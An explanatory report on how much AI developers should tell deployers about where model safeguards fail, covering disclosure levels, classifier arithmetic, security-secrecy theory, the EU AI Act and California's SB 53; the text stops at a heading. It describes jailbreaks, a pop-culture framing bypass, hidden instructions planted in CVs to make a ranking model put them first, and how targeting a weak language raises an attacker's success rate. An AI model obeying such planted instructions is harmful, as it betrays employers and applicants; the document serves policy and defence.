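# Telling deployers where an AI model's safeguards end without helping attackers

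## What deployers need to know about safeguards, and what attackers could learn

Safeguard disclosure means telling people outside an AI company what the protections on its model block, how often they fail, and on what kinds of input. It matters because many organisations offer AI products built on models they did not train. An upstream developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and supplies it to others. A deployer is any organisation that builds on, or runs, a model or safety tool from another supplier. The deployer answers to its end users, the people who use the finished product, for failures in protections that it did not design and usually cannot inspect, so it has good reason to ask the developer for these facts. Attackers want the same facts, and this conflict came up in 2025 and 2026 in European and Californian law, in what OpenAI and Anthropic published about their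 own products, and in confidential testing by the US government.

A retailer of household and garden products might want a chatbot for its website and pay for a hosted model to run it. The model stays on the developer's computers, and the retailer's software sends each customer's question there and gets back an answer. Most customers will ask questions such as which weedkiller is safe around dogs, but a few people will want help using the products to hurt someone.

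A safeguard is any measure meant to stop the model from giving such help. Developers train models to refuse, and they also filter inputs and outputs, limit who gets access, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. The filter is often a classifier, a separate AI system that scores how harmful a request, answer or image appears. The classifier flags or blocks any item that scores above a chosen threshold.

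Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier flags 950 of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, or 990. Recall is 95 per cent, but precision is only 49 per cent because slightly more than half of the flagged requests are harmless. A lower threshold would raise recall but usually lower precision, and gardeners whose questions went unanswered would complain to the retailer.

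Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. The safety boundary is the line between what the safeguards should block and what they let through, including known failures.

Developers report parts of that boundary in a model card or system card, a document that describes a model's intended uses, test results, safeguards and limits. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces model cards to a 2018 proposal. It credits Meta with formalising the broader system card, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact and not from the model alone. The five authors work at Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses. They consider the section on known weaknesses perhaps the most useful part of a card for adopters, because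 it shows them where to add their own filters or human checks. They also complain that sections, metrics and risk categories differ so much between companies that buyers can hardly compare the cards.

### Five levels of detail

How far a disclosure helps either side depends first on how specific it is.

Level 1 is what the developer intends the safeguards to block. The retailer can use this information to see which risks it must handle itself. For example, a filter against chemical weapons won't stop the model from giving the wrong dose for slug pellets. The retailer can also predict which legitimate questions the model will refuse. An attacker gains little from this information, because a few blunt requests would reveal much the same.

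At level 2, the developer discloses how often the safeguard succeeds and fails, with some description of the test. The retailer can then compare suppliers and decide whether a second filter is worth the money. An attacker learns which supplier has the weakest filter, but not which kinds of input it tends to miss. Only coarse rates belong at this level, since a developer that reports recall separately for every language and format has in effect moved to level 3.

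Level 3 covers the kinds of input on which the safeguards fail, such as a particular language, file format, conversation length or way of framing the subject. A deployer can use this information to focus its own filter on those inputs, or to block any that its product does not need. An attacker can use it to skip most of the search for a weakness.

Level 4 is the operating settings: thresholds, the written instructions for a classifier, and its training data. A deployer that runs a classifier itself would struggle to tune it without some of these. The retailer would gain little from them, because its developer runs the filter and the retailer could not change the settings. An attacker could use them to build an approximate copy and practice against it in private, without risking the loss of an account. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call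 this transferability, meaning that the design of a detection system can sometimes serve as a guide to avoiding it.

Level 5 is a reproducible method of getting past the safeguards, including the prompts or steps. A deployer can run it against its own product and check whether a fix works. An attacker with hardly any skill can also use it, without further information.

Who gains from a leak therefore depends on the level. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. At level 5, that zone includes people with almost no expertise. At level 3, it covers those who could turn a hint into a working prompt but lack the time or money to map a filter's failures themselves. The most capable attackers gain least at every level because they would discover the knowledge anyway.

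A developer also chooses who receives a fact and when, and Shevlane and Dafoe argue that both choices affect the balance as much as the content does. The audience may be the public, every paying customer, a few vetted deployers under a confidentiality agreement, or a government tester. With redaction, the published version of a document omits a passage that selected readers can still see. The developer may share the fact at any point from before a product's launch to after a flaw is repaired. Coordinated disclosure, a custom in software security, sets both the audience and the timing. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay.

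Attack data offers some evidence that these choices matter, though the data comes from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on vulnerabilities that were fully disclosed to the public with attacks on those disclosed through a limited channel. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report.

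Developers can have competitive reasons for withholding information, as well as safety reasons. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises the law professor Peter Swire's 2006 argument that the incentive to disclose depends on two largely separate judgements, one about security and one about competitive advantage. A deployer cannot easily tell whether a company that withholds its level 2 figures is protecting the public or its sales.

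### Two filters in a row

The case for level 3 is easiest to see in arithmetic. All the figures that follow are invented.

The upstream filter misses 50 of 1,000 harmful test requests. The retailer adds its own filter, which has a recall of 80 per cent. If that filter also catches 80 per cent of the 50, ten requests get through both filters.

But the 80 per cent came from a test on harmful requests in general, where the second filter caught 800 of 1,000 and missed 200. Nothing in either company's figures shows whether the 50 upstream misses fall among the 800 or the 200. If all 50 fall among the 200, the second filter removes none of them. If none do, it removes them all. The number that gets through both is

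1,000 × P(first filter misses) × P(second filter misses, given that the first has missed)

and the answer of ten depends on setting the last term at 20 per cent, as if the two filters failed independently. Level 2 figures for each filter fix the first probability and leave the second anywhere from 0 to 1.

Two filters are unlikely to fail independently, because filters built from similar examples tend to have similar gaps and some requests are hard to recognise. Shevlane and Dafoe report a related result from the makers of Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles and could also detect them. Once the detection system had removed the articles it could catch, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector received many of the new articles to train on. The items that get past a filter are not a representative sample of the items it screened. Only testing both filters on the same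 items can show how much their gaps overlap.

A level 3 fact might be that 100 of the 1,000 test requests were in a second language, and that 40 of the upstream filter's 50 misses were among them. If the retailer's filter misses all 100 of those requests and 100 of the 900 in English, its recall is still 80 per cent. But it lets through all 40 of the second-language misses and about one of the ten English ones, so roughly 41 of the 50 get past both filters, where the retailer had expected ten. A retailer that knows the upstream filter is weak in that language can send those requests to its staff, or buy a filter that handles them, and reduce the 41 to about one.

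Publishing the same fact would help an attacker just as directly. An attacker who draws requests at random from the test mix gets past the upstream filter on 5 per cent of attempts on average, while one who uses only the second language gets past it on 40 per cent. If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, and attempts are independent, the first attacker has a 23 per cent chance of getting something through before losing the account, and the second has a 92 per cent chance.

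The retailer could look for the weak spot itself by sending harmful test requests through the developer's service. It would need a stock of such requests, people able to judge the answers, and the developer's permission, since the testing would look like an attack to the developer. Shevlane and Dafoe ask of any disclosure whether attackers and defenders would have gained the knowledge anyway. A patient attacker quite possibly would, but the retailer probably would not, which is an argument for telling the retailer.

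### Three older arguments about secrecy

The argument for openness predates AI. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm to its users. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must lie in the choice of keys alone and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

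Kerckhoffs objected to relying on secret tables, dictionaries and machines, but he accepted that the key must be secret. His objection was partly that when too many people hold a secret system, it is at risk in every engagement that any of them joins. His third requirement adds that correspondents must be able to change the key at will. Petitcolas concludes from these two points that secrets in any security system should be few and easy to replace, because each one is a possible point of breakage.

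Kerckhoffs's standard is hard to apply to model safeguards because they have no key. The closest equivalent is a threshold, which a developer can change quickly, but changing it trades missed attacks against blocked customers and doesn't remove the weak spot. A list of the inputs on which a classifier fails describes the classifier itself, so replacing that secret may mean training the classifier again. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the developer shouldn't rely on keeping such a list secret. Applied strictly, the standard would have the developer repair the filter and stop hiding the list. That is sound advice for anyone who can build a filter as strong as a good cipher, but the filter in the example misses one request in 20. Kerckhoffs's point about how many people share a secret still applies, because a level 3 fact sent to thousands of deployers is unlikely to stay with them.

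Swire's 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, examines when secrecy works. It contrasts the computer expert's slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime slogan that loose lips sink ships. Swire sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. In his open-source paradigm, disclosure helps defenders and gives attackers little, while in his military paradigm the reverse is true. His other two paradigms are information sharing and the public domain. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) told readers of a security mailing list that both slogans are often wrong. Level 3 is a difficult case under this scheme because disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders.

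Swire's answer depends largely on whether attacks are repeated. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit works well against the first trespasser but badly against the next, who has heard where it is, unless the owner keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones. Swire's later model includes a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attempt. However, *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) points out that the model ranks its factors only as high or low, without numbers.

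Secrecy is less useful for a hosted chatbot because attackers can try repeatedly, and a refusal shows them something about what the safeguards block. The developer can reduce how much attackers learn from each attempt (L) by closing their accounts, which makes further testing harder, and by retraining or adjusting its classifiers between attacks, which makes earlier lessons out of date. It can also monitor accounts without interrupting them. Swire distinguishes a hidden pit, which an intruder discovers by falling in, from a hidden camera, which an intruder may pass many times without learning that it exists. By that reasoning, secrecy protects silent monitoring far better than it protects a filter that visibly blocks requests.

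Swire also found that disclosure helps most when there are many third-party users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command to put defences in place. Deployers partly fit this description. There are many of them, and a developer cannot order them to install better filters, though a contract might help. But the developer knows who its customers are and can write to them privately, although an attacker can become a customer too.

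Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to AI researchers who had adopted disclosure practices from computer security. They observed that in computer security, a patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. They doubted that the same holds for AI, and tentatively concluded that publication would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone, which exploited a weakness no patch can fix, people's trust in a familiar voice.

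The paper's claim that AI weaknesses are harder to fix concerns the social world that AI acts upon, so it should not be cited as a claim about holes in a model's own filters. Two questions from its framework still apply to those filters. The first is whether someone can impose the repair centrally. The developer of a hosted model can, because changing the filter once changes it for every deployer, and most software can't be fixed that easily. The second is whether the weakness is inherent in the system or could be removed by a superficial change. Here filters compare less well with software. A classifier that fails on a kind of input may need new training data, and the retrained version may catch the examples in that data but still miss similar inputs. A rule of publishing weaknesses only after they are fixed therefore depends on a fix that may never come.

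### Open design and restricted exploits

To satisfy both sides, Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose publishing a system's design, evaluation methods, governance and "high-level hazards". They would share the exact routes of attack and the details that trigger a defence only through trusted channels. Their examples of such restricted material are the prompts that hired testers used, filter thresholds, and recipes for bypassing a filter. They argue from open-source software, where they say openness helped people find flaws faster and fix them sooner. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against carrying this inference over from software without examining it, and it holds for safeguards only to the extent that finding a flaw leads to removing it.

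The division is clear for the lowest and highest of the five levels. Intended coverage and test methods, which include level 1 and most of level 2, are public. Thresholds (level 4) and bypass recipes (level 5) stay restricted. Level 3 appears on neither list. "High-level hazards" could mean that the chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, which adds little to level 1, or it could mean the kind of question that prompts that advice.

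Their worked example supports the second reading. Users of an imaginary health chatbot obtain dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. Engineers respond by making a separate safety-check model more sensitive to such questions and adding a line to the chatbot's standing instructions. The company then publishes a new version of its card, which describes the flaw as a bypass through "social/pop-culture framing", but keeps the incident report behind an internal link. This is a level 3 disclosure to the public, protected by its timing, because the company publishes it after making the changes. The new card also includes the added line in its documentation of the standing instructions, which comes close to level 4.

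This seems right for a flaw that can be repaired quickly and completely. Attackers read about a flaw that no longer exists, and deployers learn what sort of weakness the system is prone to. The example is less reassuring about flaws that take longer to repair. The paper describes the incident as a new variant of a known hazard, so the company had met something like it before, and greater sensitivity to celebrity names is a modest fix. Anyone deploying that chatbot would also have had no warning until the repair was finished. The example gives no guidance on whether the public card should name the kind of input that triggers a flaw with no repair in sight.

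The paper's approach could handle such a case, but the paper doesn't extend it that far. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that a developer can automatically generate two versions of the card, a public one and an internal one with details unsuitable for release. The retailer is neither part of the developer nor just another member of the public. It is also unclear whether the retailer may use the trusted channels. The paper's definition of an embargoed security flaw lists developers, security teams and affected vendors among those who may know before publication, and a shop with a chatbot may or may not count as an affected vendor.

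## EU documentation duties toward companies that build on a model

Under the AI Act, a 2024 European Union regulation, a "downstream provider" is a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks and fit into many products. The Act calls the model's developer its "provider". It uses "deployer" more narrowly than the previous section did, for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A retailer that builds its own chatbot on a hosted model and runs it under its own name is a downstream provider. If the retailer rents a finished chatbot from a software firm, it is only a deployer, and the software firm has the right to the model's documentation.

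### What Article 53 requires

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires a developer to draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build on the model. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the items listed in Annex XII. The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the text as of 27 July 2026, including the amendments of that year's Digital Omnibus.

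The documentation duty includes a reservation for intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but none for safety. A developer that withholds a filter's weak spots to keep them from attackers would therefore have to justify this as commercial confidentiality. That makes it even harder for a customer to tell whether the developer's real reason is commercial or security-related.

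Under Article 53(1)(a), the developer must also keep a fuller file that includes the model's testing process and evaluation results. The developer must provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. Point (b), which covers documentation for downstream providers, doesn't mention evaluation results.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture public, are exempt from both duties. The exemption does not cover models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced models, whose capabilities could do serious harm on a large scale. A company that runs an exempt model on its own computers has no hosted filter in front of the model and no developer who can repair the safeguards centrally, so it arguably needs the documentation more than the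 retailer does.

### Annex XII, item by item

The *Annex XII* page on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's website about the Act lists eleven items. The table shows where each falls among the five levels of detail.

| Annex XII item | What it covers | Level of detail about safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1(a) | Intended tasks, and the kinds of system the model can go into | Level 1, indirectly |
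| 1(b) | Acceptable use policies | Level 1: what users may not do, but not which rules the safeguards enforce |
| 1(c) | Release date and methods of distribution | None |
| 1(d) | Interaction with outside hardware and software | None |
| 1(e) | Versions of relevant software | None |
| 1(f) | Architecture and number of parameters | None |
| 1(g) | Types and formats of input and output | None |
| 1(h) | Licence | None |
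| 2(a) | Technical means of integration, such as instructions for use | Level 1 at most, if the instructions recommend safeguards |
| 2(b) | Types, formats and maximum size of input and output | None |
| 2(c) | Type, origin and curation of training, testing and validation data | Level 1 at most, if the developer describes removing harmful material |

Only four items concern safeguards, and none goes beyond level 1. The list doesn't cover how often the safeguards fail or on what kinds of input. Item 2(c) concerns the data used to train the model, so it doesn't reach level 4, which includes the data used to train a classifier.

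The retailer can still use the list to decide which inputs to block. Items 1(g) and 2(b) show which inputs the model accepts, such as images or very long documents. If the retailer's chatbot needs only short text questions, it can block the other inputs without knowing whether the safeguards are weaker for them. An attacker gains very little from the list, since a paying customer could find most of these facts in an afternoon.

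Annex XII is a minimum, however, and a downstream provider could argue that the general duty goes further. If a model answers dangerous questions in one language that it refuses in another, that is a limitation in any ordinary sense, and a company that doesn't know about it doesn't have a good understanding of the model. The developer could reply that the duty covers only the limitations of the model, and that a filter that screens requests before they reach the model is arguably a separate product. The developer would then have to explain weaknesses in the model's refusal training but not in its filters. This seems a poor result for a downstream provider that buys the two together and can't see where one ends and the other begins. The Commission could settle the matter by amending Annex XII, which Article 53(6) empowers it to do as the technology develops.

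### Who receives which fields of the Form

Independent experts wrote *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show compliance in some other way.

The Code's Transparency chapter includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Ticked boxes beside each field show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The main fields are divided as follows.

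| Recipients | Fields in the Form |
| --- | --- |
| All three | Names and release dates; brief description of the architecture; types of input and output; acceptable use policy; intended uses; suitable kinds of AI system; type and origin of the data; data curation |
| AI Office and downstream providers | Maximum input size; additional assets, such as code or data, that the developer makes available |
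| Downstream providers only | Maximum output size; technical means of integration; required hardware and software |
| AI Office and national authorities only | Design of the model and its training; how the developer obtained the data; subject matter, geography and languages of the data; measures to detect unsuitable data and bias; computing power and energy |

No field requires developers to report safety test results to anyone. Some fields that would at least hint at weak spots go only to the authorities, including one on the languages that the training and testing data cover. If the retailer had learned that the developer had hardly tested in a second language, it might have suspected that its upstream filter was weak in that language.

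For a few fields, the Form varies the precision by recipient. The AI Office receives a model's number of parameters to at least two significant figures, such as 73 billion, while national authorities and downstream providers receive only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. The Form has no field for safeguards, but the same method would suit them. The AI Office could receive recall for each language and file format, and downstream providers could receive a coarser figure with a warning about the weakest category.

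Developers should give downstream providers the fields meant for them proactively, but authorities have to request theirs. The AI Office makes the request, for itself or for a national authority. It must state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. It is somewhat unclear how proactive developers must be with downstream providers, because Measure 1.2 of the Code has signatories publish contact details that these providers can use to request access to the documentation.

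Under the same measure, downstream providers can request information beyond what is in the Form if they need it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their own product, and to comply with the Act. The developer must answer within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days after receiving the request, unless circumstances are exceptional. A question about how a filter performs in Polish would seem to qualify. But the trade-secret reservation applies here too, so the developer may answer with a refusal.

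### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The Code covers safeguards in its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Measure 5.1 requires these models' safeguards to be robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. A signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office before putting such a model on the market.

The Model Report contains information from most of the five levels. It lists the topics on which the developer intends the model to refuse instructions (level 1). It gives all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, and compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities (level 2). It includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything (level 4). It also includes at least five random samples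 of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If one of those evaluations was a jailbreak test, the samples could include a successful attack (level 5).

Measure 7.3 also requires a description of every safeguard and its limitations. That description could be level 3, but the Code's only example of a limitation is more general. The example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to spot. A developer could follow it without naming any kind of input that gets past a safeguard.

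The AI Office receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require. A signatory must provide access by the time the model goes on the market, but may take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. It generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office can also request more information, including detailed descriptions of the evaluations and safeguards.

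Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the report "with removals to not undermine the effectiveness of safety and/or security mitigations", and they may also remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards. Signatories have to publish it only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they don't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, one already assessed.

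Measure 10.2 lets a developer omit information from its published summary for safety reasons, which Article 53(1)(b) does not mention, as well as to protect commercial information. The developer does not have to say which reason explains a given omission, whereas California's frontier AI law requires a reason. In the EU, the AI Office can instead compare the summary with the full report to see what is missing. A downstream provider can't, and unless the developer chooses to tell it more, it has only the same summary as any attacker to learn how well the safeguards perform.

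Commitment 9 sets duties for reporting serious incidents to developers and authorities, but none for warning other downstream providers. Signatories must make it easier for downstream providers to report these incidents to the developer or the authorities. The developer must then report the causes to the authorities, including the inputs involved and any way someone got round the safeguards. If attackers got past the safeguards on one retailer's chatbot, the developer and the AI Office would learn how, but a competitor running the same model might not.

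### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 of the Act gives developers some protection against leaks of what they tell the authorities. The text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page, obliges the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, product certifiers and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, in particular trade secrets and source code. Another paragraph, in Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires adequate cybersecurity measures and the deletion of data once it is no longer needed for its original purpose. These rules matter because an attacker who got into the AI Office's collection of unredacted reports would have a description of the safeguards, and their limitations, for many leading models at once.

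It is less clear whether Article 78's confidentiality duty also binds a downstream provider. Article 53(7) extends it to any information "obtained pursuant to this Article", which should include what a developer sends its customers, and the Code's introductory note likewise applies it to all recipients of the Form's contents. But the Form's notice mentions only the AI Office and national authorities, and Article 78 refers to people carrying out tasks under the Act, which does not naturally describe a downstream provider. A developer about to share a weak spot would be wise to put confidentiality in the contract as well.

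If downstream providers have a legal duty of secrecy, the case for telling them nothing at level 3 is weaker, and the Code could treat them differently from the public. Kerckhoffs's objection to widely shared secrets still applies, but a developer could answer it by telling only the customers whose products use the affected kind of input.

### A recruitment tool

The Act comes closest to requiring level 3 in Article 13, which covers high-risk AI systems such as tools for selecting job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the company that provides such a system must supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect them. The instructions must also cover circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk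 and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

The accuracy figures are level 2, and many of the circumstances will be level 3. Article 13 has no exception for trade secrets or for protecting safeguards.

Suppose a software company uses a hosted general-purpose model to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The company is a downstream provider in relation to the model's developer. It is also the provider of a high-risk system, and the employers who buy the tool are that system's deployers.

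An applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to rank that CV first. The developer has a filter against such hidden instructions. Suppose, with invented figures, the developer knows the filter misses 40 per cent of them in one file format and very few in any other. The software company runs its own test with 200 doctored CVs, only two of them in that format. The filter has a 36 per cent chance of catching both, leaving the company to see nothing wrong. Even if one got through, it would look like an isolated miss among 200.

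If the developer told the company about the format, the weakness would become a known circumstance. Stating it in the instructions would reveal it to every employer that buys the tool, and before long some applicants would know which format to use. The company would do better to stop accepting that format or to convert such files into a safer one. If this works, the weakness no longer affects the tool, and the instructions need only list the accepted file types, which Article 13 covers separately as specifications for input data. Employers and applicants then learn nothing that would help an attacker. This fix depends on the developer telling the company about the format, which is the strongest practical argument for private disclosure at level 3.

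Misuse by employers is harder to handle. A recruiter might ask the tool to mark down applicants who seem likely to become pregnant. The model's training makes it refuse most such requests, but suppose some phrasings get through. The instructions have to cover foreseeable misuse of this sort, even though the people reading them are the ones who might attempt it. The company can reasonably write that the tool sometimes complies with discriminatory requests, and tell employers to keep records and review them. That describes the circumstance without disclosing the phrasings that work, and nothing in Article 13 requires disclosing them. However, the article also requires the information to be "complete", and an employer facing a claim from a rejected applicant could argue that a general warning was incomplete.

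To write honest instructions, the company needs facts from the model's developer. It starts with the fields in the Form, which include no test results. They also leave out the developer's measures to detect bias in the training data, because those go only to the authorities, although a recruitment company has an obvious use for them. The company can then send a request under Measure 1.2 and wait up to 14 days. Its best legal argument is that Article 53(1)(b) is partly meant to enable downstream providers to comply with the Act, including Article 13.

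Article 25(4) of the Act, in the amended version on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the necessary information, capabilities and technical access. The amended paragraph explicitly mentions AI models. According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, the aim is to enable providers that rely on other companies' components to comply fully. CERRE also warns that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. For example, the recruitment company might buy its access through a cloud service and have no contract with the model's developer.

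Article 25(4) also gives the company a reason to ask for technical access, which it could use to run the doctored CVs in bulk with the developer's permission. But a small software company has little power to set terms for a developer with thousands of customers, and the two may well disagree about what information is "necessary". The company will probably not receive the Model Report, the detailed evaluation results or the passages missing from the public summary.

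The developer also has a reason to tell the company little. Once the company knows of a weakness that it can't remove, Article 13 pushes it to tell the employers, so a confidential disclosure may not stay confidential. Not knowing about the weakness doesn't fully protect the company, because the duty also covers foreseeable circumstances, and a reasonable builder of recruitment software should foresee hidden instructions in CVs. But it would foresee them only in general terms, and would not know which file format to block.

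An employer can end up in the same position. Under Article 25(1), quoted in RGPD's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a company that puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system legally becomes its provider, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. A staffing agency that sold the tool under its own brand could therefore have to explain to its clients the weaknesses of a model it had never dealt with directly.

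### What developers disclose in practice

The best evidence on what developers actually disclose comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed many of the indicators and made some stricter.

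Five indicators concern mitigations, the Index's term for measures that reduce a model's risks, and companies averaged 37 per cent on them. Eight of the 13 companies listed the mitigations they had added after the model's initial training, and five explained which risk each one addressed. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their mitigations worked. No company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such an evaluation. Eight companies scored on the fifth indicator, which covers protection against theft of the model.

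Developers scored much higher on help to customers, averaging 75 per cent on five indicators for "downstream mitigations". These include whether the developer offers or recommends defences against attack for companies that build on the model, and whether it provides documentation on responsible use. Meta scored 80 per cent on downstream mitigations but zero on its own model's mitigations. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 100 and 80 on the two measures, and xAI scored 40 and zero. A typical developer advises customers to add safeguards but doesn't publish how well its own safeguards work.

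Wan and colleagues count the zero for repeatable evaluations as a lack of transparency, which is fair for most kinds of testing. But the prompts in a test of safeguards may include some that got past them, and publishing those would be a level 5 disclosure. A developer could safely earn the point only by leaving those prompts out or fixing the weakness first. The indicators also don't cover which kinds of input the safeguards fail on, so a developer that privately warned its customers about a language in which its mitigations are weak would earn no points for it on the Index.

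The Index measures what companies make public, whereas the documents due under Article 53(1)(b) can stay private, so a company with a low score may still be telling its customers a good deal. The scores cover each developer's flagship model as of May 2025, before the Code existed, and the researchers believe the Code did not influence the scores. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, was also vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's Transparency chapter.

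So far, commercial pressure may have mattered more than the law. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses scored far higher overall than the rest, and they suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. The mitigation scores only partly support that explanation. The four business-focused developers average 60 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers, but Anthropic and OpenAI, both in the second group, each scored 80 per cent.

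### Dates and enforcement

The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Wan and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date from which penalties apply, so by early October 2026 the power to penalise had existed for only two months. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, the supervisor can evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions. The Commission has issued guidelines on the scope of the duties and runs a service desk for companies with questions.

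The duties on high-risk systems apply later because the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* page gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. Until December 2027, a recruitment company that asks a developer where its filter fails cannot say that Article 13 already requires the company to tell employers. The company has to rely on the vaguer right to a good understanding of the model's limitations.

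## Redactions under California's frontier AI law

California requires developers to give a reason when they remove text from the safety documents they must publish, whereas the EU does not require a reason for removals from published summaries. The rule is part of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the act as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the act's text.

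SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Wrong advice about slug pellets and a biased ranking of job applicants both fall far outside this definition.

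### What developers must publish

Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they handle catastrophic risk in general. It covers the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors to test those safeguards, and the security of the model. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. A deployer can learn from the framework how the company makes decisions, but probably not how well the filter on a particular model works.

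The transparency report is more useful to deployers. Every frontier developer must publish one before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and may include it in a system card. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, which are level 1 facts. It must also list the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces. If the retailer's second language isn't listed, the retailer has a reason to test the chatbot in that language or leave the language out of the product. Safeguards may still be weak in a listed language, since the law requires the developer to list the languages the model supports but not to say which ones it has tested.

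Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These summaries could include level 2 figures for a biological weapons filter, but SB 53 doesn't require any particular figure. The report must give people a way to contact the developer. Unlike the EU's voluntary Code, the law sets no deadline for an answer and gives companies that build on the model no right to further information.

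### The redaction clause

A developer may remove text from these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as it can without undermining the reason for the redaction, and keep the full text for five years.

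How much a deployer learns from a redacted report depends on how the developer describes what it removed. Suppose a report states that a biological weapons filter misses more requests in one of the model's 20 supported languages, and the developer removes the name of the language. If the developer writes "text removed for public safety", a retailer using the model would learn almost nothing. If it writes that it has removed the name of a language in which the filter is weaker, a retailer that sells in three languages would know what to ask the developer about. But an attacker would also know that the weak spot is one of 20 languages, all of which the law requires the developer to list. The developer could reveal less by writing that the filter is weaker for "one category of input", and tell affected customers the rest in private.

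The clause also has a gap. SB 53 requires summaries, and a developer whose summary never mentions the language in which its model's safeguards are weak has nothing to redact. It doesn't have to disclose or justify the omission, or keep any redacted text for five years. A careful developer that names the language and then redacts the name takes on all three duties.

The law limits this kind of omission by barring frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A claim that the filter works well "in all supported languages" would be hard to defend if the developer knew otherwise. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a vague summary may not mislead anyone.

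### Who can check

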